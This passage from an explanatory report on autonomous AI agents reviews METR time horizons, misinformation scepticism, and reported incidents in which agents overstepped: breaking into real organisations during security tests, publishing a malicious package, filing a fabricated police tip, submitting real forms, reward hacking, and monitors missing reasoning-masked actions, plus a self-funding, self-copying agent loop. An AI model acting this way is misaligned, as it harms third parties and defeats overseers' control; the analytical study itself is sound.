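By the same formula, cutting an agent's error rate to a fifth lets it handle tasks about five times as long. An agent with a 5% error rate has an even chance of completing about 14 steps, and one with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing about 69. Because the runtime shows agents the result of each action, they can also notice some of their mistakes and try again, though a payment to the wrong person is harder to retry than a failed search. If the agent with the 5% error rate catches half of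 its errors and retries those steps once, its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 59%.

Some goals need only one success in many attempts, so an agent that usually fails can still be likely to achieve them. If an attempt works 0.5% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99%. Someone sending fraudulent messages to 1,000 strangers is in roughly this position, because he needs only one of them to pay and loses almost nothing from most failures.

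Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, and the people they are trying to fool may warn each other. A bank that sees the first hundred attempts can block the other nine hundred. In the extreme case, a 0.5% success rate could mean that the agent always succeeds against one target in 200 and never against the rest. A thousand attempts on a single target would then be no more likely to succeed than one.

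METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had even odds on every task, ten independent attempts would almost guarantee a success at each. If it really cannot do the tasks it always failed, no number of attempts would take it much beyond two thirds of the tasks. But METR normally makes only six attempts at each task, and an agent with a 0.5% chance of success would fail all six 97% of the time. The test therefore cannot rule out the rare success that a patient attacker is counting on.

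Other goals need everything to keep working. An agent that pays for its own server has to pay every bill, and a secret campaign has to go undetected the whole time. If thirty false accounts each have a 1% chance of being caught in any month, independently of the others, the chance that all thirty last a year is 0.99³⁶⁰, or under 3%. Losing one account doesn't necessarily expose the others, but it may if they share a server or writing style. Agents are less likely than human helpers to talk to a journalist, but their mistakes can still expose a campaign.

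Nor does unreliability make an agent harmless. An agent that books the wrong hall has failed at its task and still spent the deposit.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of what agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person takes to do it, though the agent is often several times faster. METR hires professionals and times them on many of the tasks, has each model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

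The first four rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which re-estimated METR's figures in January with a larger set of tasks. These four are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that affected its measurements. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
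|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. The model's 80% horizon was only about 4 hours on the chart that the writer Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

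Arithmetic explains some of this gap. If, in every minute of work, an agent had the same small chance of a mistake that ruined the task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap for Mythos Preview is wider, probably because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as they did for GPT-5. To find an 80% success rate, METR has to go down to task lengths at which the model fails few tasks.

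The success rate a system needs depends on who checks its work. A contribution to the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* calls a 50% success rate transformative if a person reviews each result and discards the failures, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer. It puts the rate needed for unsupervised commercial use somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. As a rough extrapolation using METR's type of curve, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours would imply a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. The last two figures are illustrative, and a slightly different curve would change them a good deal.

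METR published a newer set of measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the measurements as evidence of fast progress that is getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models are weaker at judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests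 and was not surprised by the results.

The trend in these measurements is more reliable than the individual values. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive,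 but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. On the messier half of METR's original tasks, no model at the time had a success rate above 30%. The missing features are the ones a connected system meets most often, since strangers reply to it, other people's agents compete with it, and it cannot always get its money back.

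Figures from inside AI companies support the sceptics' view that agents still often fail. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after the results are adjusted in the agents' favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

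These numbers are far below a working week. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so the results give little reason to expect agents to stay this unreliable. For now, they suggest that a connected system is much more useful to someone who can discard its failures than to someone who needs a long, unsupervised project to succeed.

### Scarce attention

The third sceptical argument is that agents can produce endless text but that this probably doesn't matter. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier respond to the fear that generative AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation.

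On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. It is already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and these people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but more popular in more corrupt ones. People who want misinformation can already find it, and everyone else has limited attention.

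Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that improving the quality of misinformation would not do much to spread it either, because people overwhelmingly read mainstream sources, which can also use AI to improve. Suppose someone reads 100 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI makes reliable articles 1% more appealing, that person reads one more of them. Misleading articles would have to become 100% more appealing to gain one reading too. The researchers estimate that AI would have to improve misleading articles 20 to 100 times as much as reliable ones for both to gain equally, and they know of no argument for expecting this.

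On personalisation, they reply that the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, and that targeted political advertising has small effects at best. They add that language models hold no direct information about individual users. That last point is weaker now, because an agent with a social media account can read what a person has posted and keep notes. Their overall view has not changed much. In the later *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay again call current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence" and advise people to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

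This is a strong argument against the fear that a flood of false articles will mislead large numbers of people, but a much weaker one against the fear of the thirty friendly accounts in the local gardening group. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that chatbots might pose as real people on social media, form relationships and only then pass on misinformation, but they set the possibility aside as entirely speculative. Two years later, Schroeder and colleagues made something very similar their main concern. Such accounts post where residents are already reading, so they don't have to win new attention. They would still have to change people's minds, which is difficult, and persuasion experiments can test whether conversation does this better than advertising.

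Scarce attention can also make a flood of text more harmful when the recipient, unlike a newspaper reader, can't ignore it. A planning office that has to read every objection would have to read all ten thousand if that many arrived. Simon, Altay and Mercier were writing about public opinion, mostly in wealthy democracies with strong news media, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

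### The questions in dispute

Sceptics can accept that agents are improving quickly and that some people will misuse them. Their real differences with those who are alarmed come down to these questions:

1. **Do agents stay within what they were asked to do?** Bengio expects capable agents to pursue aims of their own and to persist when people object. Sceptics expect faults that owners can find and correct, as they do with other software.
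2. **Can an agent pay for itself and keep running?** A rogue system needs money and computing for as long as it operates. Sceptics doubt that an agent can earn enough, or avoid a fatal mistake for long enough.
3. **Do automated accounts change what people think and do?** Schroeder and colleagues, like Chaudhary and Penn, think that conversation, trusted personas and false consensus could succeed where advertising does little. Simon, Altay and Mercier think that persuasion is hard whoever attempts it.
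4. **Can automated messages and filings move or overwhelm institutions?** Sceptics rely on institutions to keep people in control. That becomes harder if agents can use up officials' time or imitate public demand.
5. **Do many agents together produce outcomes nobody chose?** The argument from competition says they can, even when each agent works properly. Sceptics see people behind much of what looks like collective behaviour, and people did write many of the posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents.
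6. **Do safeguards hold?** Sceptics trust spending limits, approval steps, platforms, payment firms and courts to contain most failures. The alarmed expect capable agents to get round these limits, determined owners to remove them, or competition to wear them away.

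## Do agents stay within what they were asked to do?

An agent can make a mistake while still doing only what it was asked, as when the repair café volunteer's agent books a hall with a flight of stairs. If the agent finds every hall full, gets into one hall's booking system and cancels a choir practice to free the Saturday, it has gone beyond what she asked, even though it is still trying to arrange her bicycle morning. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed enough real cases of agents overstepping to test what Bengio and the sceptics expect of them.

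### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious cases happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, testers invent a company, hide a piece of text (the flag) on one of its computers, and tell the agent to break in and find it. Attacking is part of the task, so an agent oversteps only when it attacks somebody outside the exercise.

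The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, when OpenAI was running agents on CyberGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models find unknown security flaws. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that reached the systems running Hugging Face's live service. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* adds that investigators later found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used to communicate.

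The breach prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August the company found a seventh run, from January, among records that its first search had missed. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

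Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. The seven runs make up four incidents, each involving a different model:

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Who was affected | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | The company, whose exposed database held several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
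| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed | 15 outside systems that ran it, and a security firm whose database the model then entered | Explained the signs away |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The company, which had no connection to the exercise | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
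| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Luck helped limit the harm from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. PyPI removed the package within an hour. If ordinary programmers had installed the package first, it could have done much more damage.

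Claude was online by mistake in these four incidents, but the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access on purpose. In August 2026 the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in those tests. As in Anthropic's own exercises, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking.

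### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline and seemed to believe it. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now identifies two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

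The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from the Mythos 5 run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it had reached was probably a simulation, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. When security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

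Anthropic ran several experiments to find out whether this was an honest mistake. In one, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the run, one at a time. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

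The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. The share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see.

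In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. If the model had gone ahead only because it was mistaken, correcting the mistake should have changed its behaviour. It abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated outright that it was dealing with a live computer on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

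These experiments have weaknesses. They replay fragments of a long record, and other language models graded most of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though its findings were less flattering than its first account. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. The research model's decision to stop is less encouraging than it looked in July, because the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic replayed that run from earlier points.

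### Ordinary tasks on live websites

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 were much less severe, but they are better evidence about everyday use because most of them began with ordinary tasks. In one, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

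Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police department called the delay unacceptable. It said its own safeguards had limited the effect but did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with information about a killing.

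Other models submitted real government forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model asked to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form. In a separate test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

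According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 visa applications through the department's public website. All 20 were incomplete, so the department processed none. They may be the forms that the unreleased model submitted, but this is a guess because Anthropic did not name the agencies involved.

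In the remaining cases, a model worked around an obstacle. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a way to run its calculation on the university's server without permission. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that a government body normally charges for. One of these cases happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for everyday work, so the behaviour is not confined to tests. Anthropic describes most of it as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish.

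In a similar case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the BBC, the agent reached private data. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. OpenAI apologised in September.

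### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

A list of incidents shows that agents sometimes overstep, but not how often. For that, someone also has to know how many times agents could have overstepped and did not. In a few cases the companies and testers have published a number to divide by:

| Where the cases came from | Runs with a break-in or unsanctioned action | Runs examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
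| Anthropic's July review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |

The highest of these shares is more than five million times the lowest, although all three sets of models included Mythos 5. The shares differ mainly because the runs gave the agents very different opportunities. Anthropic's wider search covered almost every kind of record it had, including many in which the model had no internet access and no reason to attack anyone. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The institute gave agents a hacking task, a live internet connection and no safeguards. Its figure of 8% is also imprecise, because 10 cases in 122 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

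These figures don't measure how likely the volunteer's agent is to overstep next Monday. Researchers would need to know how often ordinary tasks turn out to be impossible or leave the agent unsure what it may do, and how often agents then go too far, to estimate that. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use.

The number of incidents is also uncertain, because some may have gone undetected. Anthropic's first search missed the January case. One of the company's monitoring systems, when tested on the Mythos 5 run, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The wider search also relied on a Claude model to judge transcripts, so similar reasoning may have hidden other cases, although the search did find the four known incidents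 again. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had further incidents they have not detected or disclosed.

It is unclear whether to count the Hugging Face breach as one incident or as 700 of 1,200 agents taking part in an attack. The second count gives a rate of 58%, but the agents were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent. A different group of agents might have produced no attack, or one that every agent joined.

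METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 (57%) involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue is better evidence of what agents do when they overstep than of how often they deceive, because deceptive cases may be overrepresented if people find them more interesting and report them, or underrepresented if the deception worked. In five cases, an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none involved effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from the agent's records.

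Very rare behaviour can still matter, because companies run agents so often. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 100,000 tasks. Someone who gave it ten tasks a day would wait 27 years, on average, to see it happen, and would reasonably regard the agent as safe. A company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day would have about 100 cases every day. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic repeats test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour.

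### Faulty tests and vague instructions

The most reassuring explanation is that the models' behaviour followed from testers' mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view of Anthropic's four incidents, saying the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how Claude got online. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and being falsely told it was offline gave the model some reason to doubt what it saw.

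But the faulty test explains only how the models got access, not what they did with it. The same mistake affected all four models, yet one carried on against a company it had identified as real, while another stopped. A faulty connection doesn't explain the other cases either. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, the UK institute deliberately put its agents online, and many of the October cases came from public benchmarks that run on the live internet by default.

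Vague instructions explain more of these cases, most clearly the police tip. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. Its task was to make up examples, and it made up a witness statement as one of them. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive the police. Vague instructions also explain Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well. Its instructions did not say which systems it could attack, and it assumed that a real company with the right name was a legitimate target. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

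Clear instructions do a great deal to keep an agent within its task, but their effect fades quickly as the agent continues working. Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This is a problem for anyone who gives an agent a spending limit and leaves it to work for days.

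Some of the October cases don't fit either explanation. The model that submitted real government forms had a clear instruction to use the practice copy. Haiku 4.5 was told just as clearly to stop before submitting, but apparently misjudged which button was last. This mistake broke an instruction, but it was an ordinary error, like booking the wrong hall.

### Training that rewards finishing the task

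Developers train agents partly by giving them many practice tasks, scoring the results and reinforcing whatever scored well. If a model can fool the scoring, or can complete a task only by cheating, this training teaches it to cheat. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. A model that has learned to get past every obstacle in training may also try to get past real restrictions.

Anthropic has evidence of such defects in its own practice tasks. In spring 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that did not work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

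The company then tested the effect of such training by deliberately training an Opus-class model on 80 real practice tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. It put this model and eight of its ordinary models into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, in which the assigned task had no honest solution. The deliberately trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. The 38% estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from about 26% to 52%, but the difference between this model and the ordinary ones is clear.

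This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such an attack, but not that it caused the real one. METR's investigation gives the connection some support, because it found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. An agent aiming for a high score has an obvious reason to do that. The explanation also fits the agents that looked for another way when a practice form or a university's tool failed.

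The explanation that training rewarded the behavior fits the biased reasoning less well. Anthropic found mild forms of this reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. In the most common form, the model decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. If training had rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on, but its frequency stayed flat or fell. Anthropic found no single root cause and cannot say why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

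Researchers can test the training explanation by keeping the instructions the same and changing whether the task can be done honestly. If agents overstep because training has taught them to finish by any means, they should overstep much less when they have an honest route or can report failure without penalty. Researchers can also compare models trained on different practice tasks. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, which had no solution within its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The figures for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 33% and 31%. Anthropic thinks better practice tasks and more alignment training caused the improvement, though several things changed between these models at once.

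The comparison supports the sceptics' view that developers can correct such faults, but the newer models still did serious simulated harm in about a third of runs. Another program was trying to provoke them, so the rate in normal use is probably much lower. They also took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is unclear how much the results should count against them.

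### Goals of the model's own

Bengio's argument depends on an agent having an unintended goal of its own, not just being eager to finish its task. Anthropic found no sign of such a goal in its four incidents. The models worked only on the exercises they were given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they were doing.

Mythos 5 did, however, try to get money without being told to. It needed to pay for a phone number to register an account, and it tried several ways of getting the money, including searching for cryptocurrency. This supports Bengio's claim that agents will seek resources. It doesn't support his claim that they will have the wrong final goal, because the money was for the task Anthropic had assigned.

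The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to judge. Unlike Claude, they coordinated, and they broke out of an environment meant to contain them. They may have been trying to understand the scoring program to do better on the test, in which case they were still pursuing the task, or at least the score. But if the score itself was their goal, they were closer to Bengio's example of a system whose main goal is to secure its own reward. The attack is consistent with both explanations. The Medicare case has even more possible explanations, since an agent might break into a data portal because of vague instructions, eagerness to finish or a goal of its own.

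Even when an agent deceives its user, its motive can be unclear. It might conceal a shortcut to get the finished work accepted, or to protect plans that the user would stop. *why did my model do that*, a study of how to diagnose models' motives, deliberately examined suspicious behaviour that several motives could explain. The goal is to have methods good enough to either build a rigorous case that a model is dangerous or show that the suspicion was a false alarm.

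Researchers would learn more about an agent's goals by changing its task than by reading its explanations. If an agent is only trying to finish its task, it should stop seeking money, accounts and computing power once it has succeeded or its owner cancels the task. An agent with a goal of its own should keep seeking them, and should pursue the same goal across unrelated tasks. The strongest evidence would be an agent sacrificing success at its assigned task to protect something else, such as its access to a server, and hiding this from the people who could stop it. Even then, researchers would have to rule out role-playing. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that it may notice a test without mentioning it.

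Why agents overstep matters less to the people affected than to those trying to prevent it. Hugging Face had to deal with 700 attackers whatever the motive. If agents overstep because they are too eager to finish, clearer limits, honest ways to give up and better training should make them safer, and some of this already seems to be working. An agent with a goal of its own might respond to the same measures by behaving well only while somebody was checking.

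## Can such a system pay for itself and keep running?

An agent that stopped following instructions would still need somebody to pay for its computing. As long as its owner pays, the owner can stop it by cancelling the payment card. A self-sustaining agent, which earns enough to pay for its own computing and can keep itself running without human help, would remove this safeguard. Even an agent that followed its instructions could keep selling its products or services after the owner who started it to make money had lost interest or died.

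### Earn, pay, adapt, copy

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what such an agent would need. The computer scientists, who work in Singapore and Berkeley, describe a loop with four parts:

1. The agent earns money online, for example by freelancing, publishing or trading, and receives it in a wallet that it controls.
2. It spends the money on the language model, servers, storage and fees, and keeps some in reserve.
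3. It keeps track of its profits, failures and bans. When a website changes its rules or a line of work stops paying, it tries something else, and goes back if the change makes things worse.
4. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server and installs a copy of itself there, including its memory and the keys to a wallet.

An ordinary OpenClaw agent does none of this, because its owner supplies the accounts and the computing. If an agent paid its own costs but ran on only one server, whoever controlled that server could still switch it off, however much money it had. Copying itself to other servers is meant to keep the agent running if that happens.

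Qu and colleagues call self-sustaining agents a near-term possibility because, they argue, all the parts already exist. Software can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, some model services and cloud companies accept it as payment, and programmers have long had standard tools for installing a program on a new server. But Qu and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Early mistakes build up over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can lose abilities. Researchers also lack good tests that measure an agent's earnings and running costs together.

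If an agent uses a model on a company's servers, each copy of the agent is only a small program with some text files and keys, but the company can cut off every copy by refusing to serve them. No supplier can do that if the agent uses an open-weight model, but the agent then has to rent machines powerful enough to run the model, which makes each copy more expensive.

### The arithmetic of survival

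An agent survives if its income exceeds what it pays for computing and fees and what it loses when websites close its accounts. Qu and colleagues write the condition for breaking even as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected income over some period and the costs are for the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their formula has no separate term for closed accounts, though a closed account can take unpaid earnings and a hard-won reputation with it. For the agent to spread, copies must also appear faster than other people remove them. Copies cost money, so how fast they appear depends on how much the agent has left over.

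Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes in $40 a day and spends $30, including losses from closed accounts, and that a new copy costs $100. The agent can then afford a copy every ten days, so a population of such agents can grow by at most 10% a day. If cloud companies and others shut down 4% of them each day, the population can still grow by 6% a day and double in about 12 days. If they shut down 12%, it shrinks by 2% a day and halves in about five weeks. The break-even shutdown rate is 10% a day, because the average copy then lasts ten days, just long enough to save the $100 for its replacement.

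If income falls from $40 to $35, the maximum growth rate halves, and at $30 the agent can't afford any copies. Copying may itself reduce income, because the copies offer the same service to the same customers.

An agent can also run out of money even if it makes a profit on average. Suppose the agent averages $40 a day because it has a one-in-ten chance each day of making a $400 sale. If it starts with $300 and spends $30 a day, it can pay its costs for ten days without a sale. About 35% of such agents (0.9¹⁰) would sell nothing in that time and shut down.

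Theft would change these sums, because an agent running on hijacked computers, like the swarm Amodei fears, pays for neither servers nor copies. But it also gives the machines' owners a reason to find and remove it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission while a team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. Mining would have let the agent use someone else's computing to earn income without needing customers.

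### Running a shop

The best-known test of whether an agent can make a profit is Anthropic's Project Vend. In the first phase, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they named Claudius, to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers, and its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for almost nothing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

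In the second phase, Claudius had more powerful models and better tools, including software to track customers, and ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic found that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but that a wide gap remained between a capable agent and a completely robust one. Customers could still manipulate Claudius, and it made legal mistakes. In another trial, reported by Futurism, someone used forged documents from "the board" to get the shop's prices cut to zero, and Claudius finished about $1,000 in debt.

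These results show that an agent can profitably run a small business that someone else has set up. Anthropic gave Claudius a machine, a place to put it and an office full of curious customers. A self-sustaining agent would have to find its own customers and pay for its model out of the profits.

Andon Labs also tests models in simulated shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The model's score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covered a competition between three models, which Claude Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, or at most about $31 a day. The test is good evidence that models can now keep a business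 going over a long series of decisions, as an agent living on its earnings would need to do. But every model starts with a business that already has a product and a market.

### Finding paid work

Agents have done much worse when they had to find something to sell. In August 2026 an agent called Kudzu, running on a laptop, emailed the technology site 404 Media to say that it had failed to earn a living. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its explanation: "Six markets priced my labor at zero". According to the agent, more widely available software already did for free everything that Kudzu could do.

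Another agent, Sami, publishes its finances on its blog, samiopenlife, where it reports losing ways to earn money because websites suspended its accounts. In a more controlled trial, seven agents had three days to make money. The company Bottleneck Labs gave each one a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to take payments, according to Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026).

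| Agent | Time | Money spent or supplied | Money earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudzu | Not given | $147.17 spent on computing | $0 |
| Sami | 79 days | $2,370 spent | $50 |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | 3 days | $300 supplied to each | $0 |

None of these results is strong evidence alone. Kudzu and Sami reported their own figures, and three days is a short time to start a business. Sami's story also shows how easily a failure can be retold as a success. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each, and that only Sami survived, by working like a freelancer. If both accounts are right, the $600 would have lasted 20 days at Sami's rate of spending, the $50 it earned would have paid for less than two more, and somebody else must have covered about $1,720 of its costs over the 79 days.

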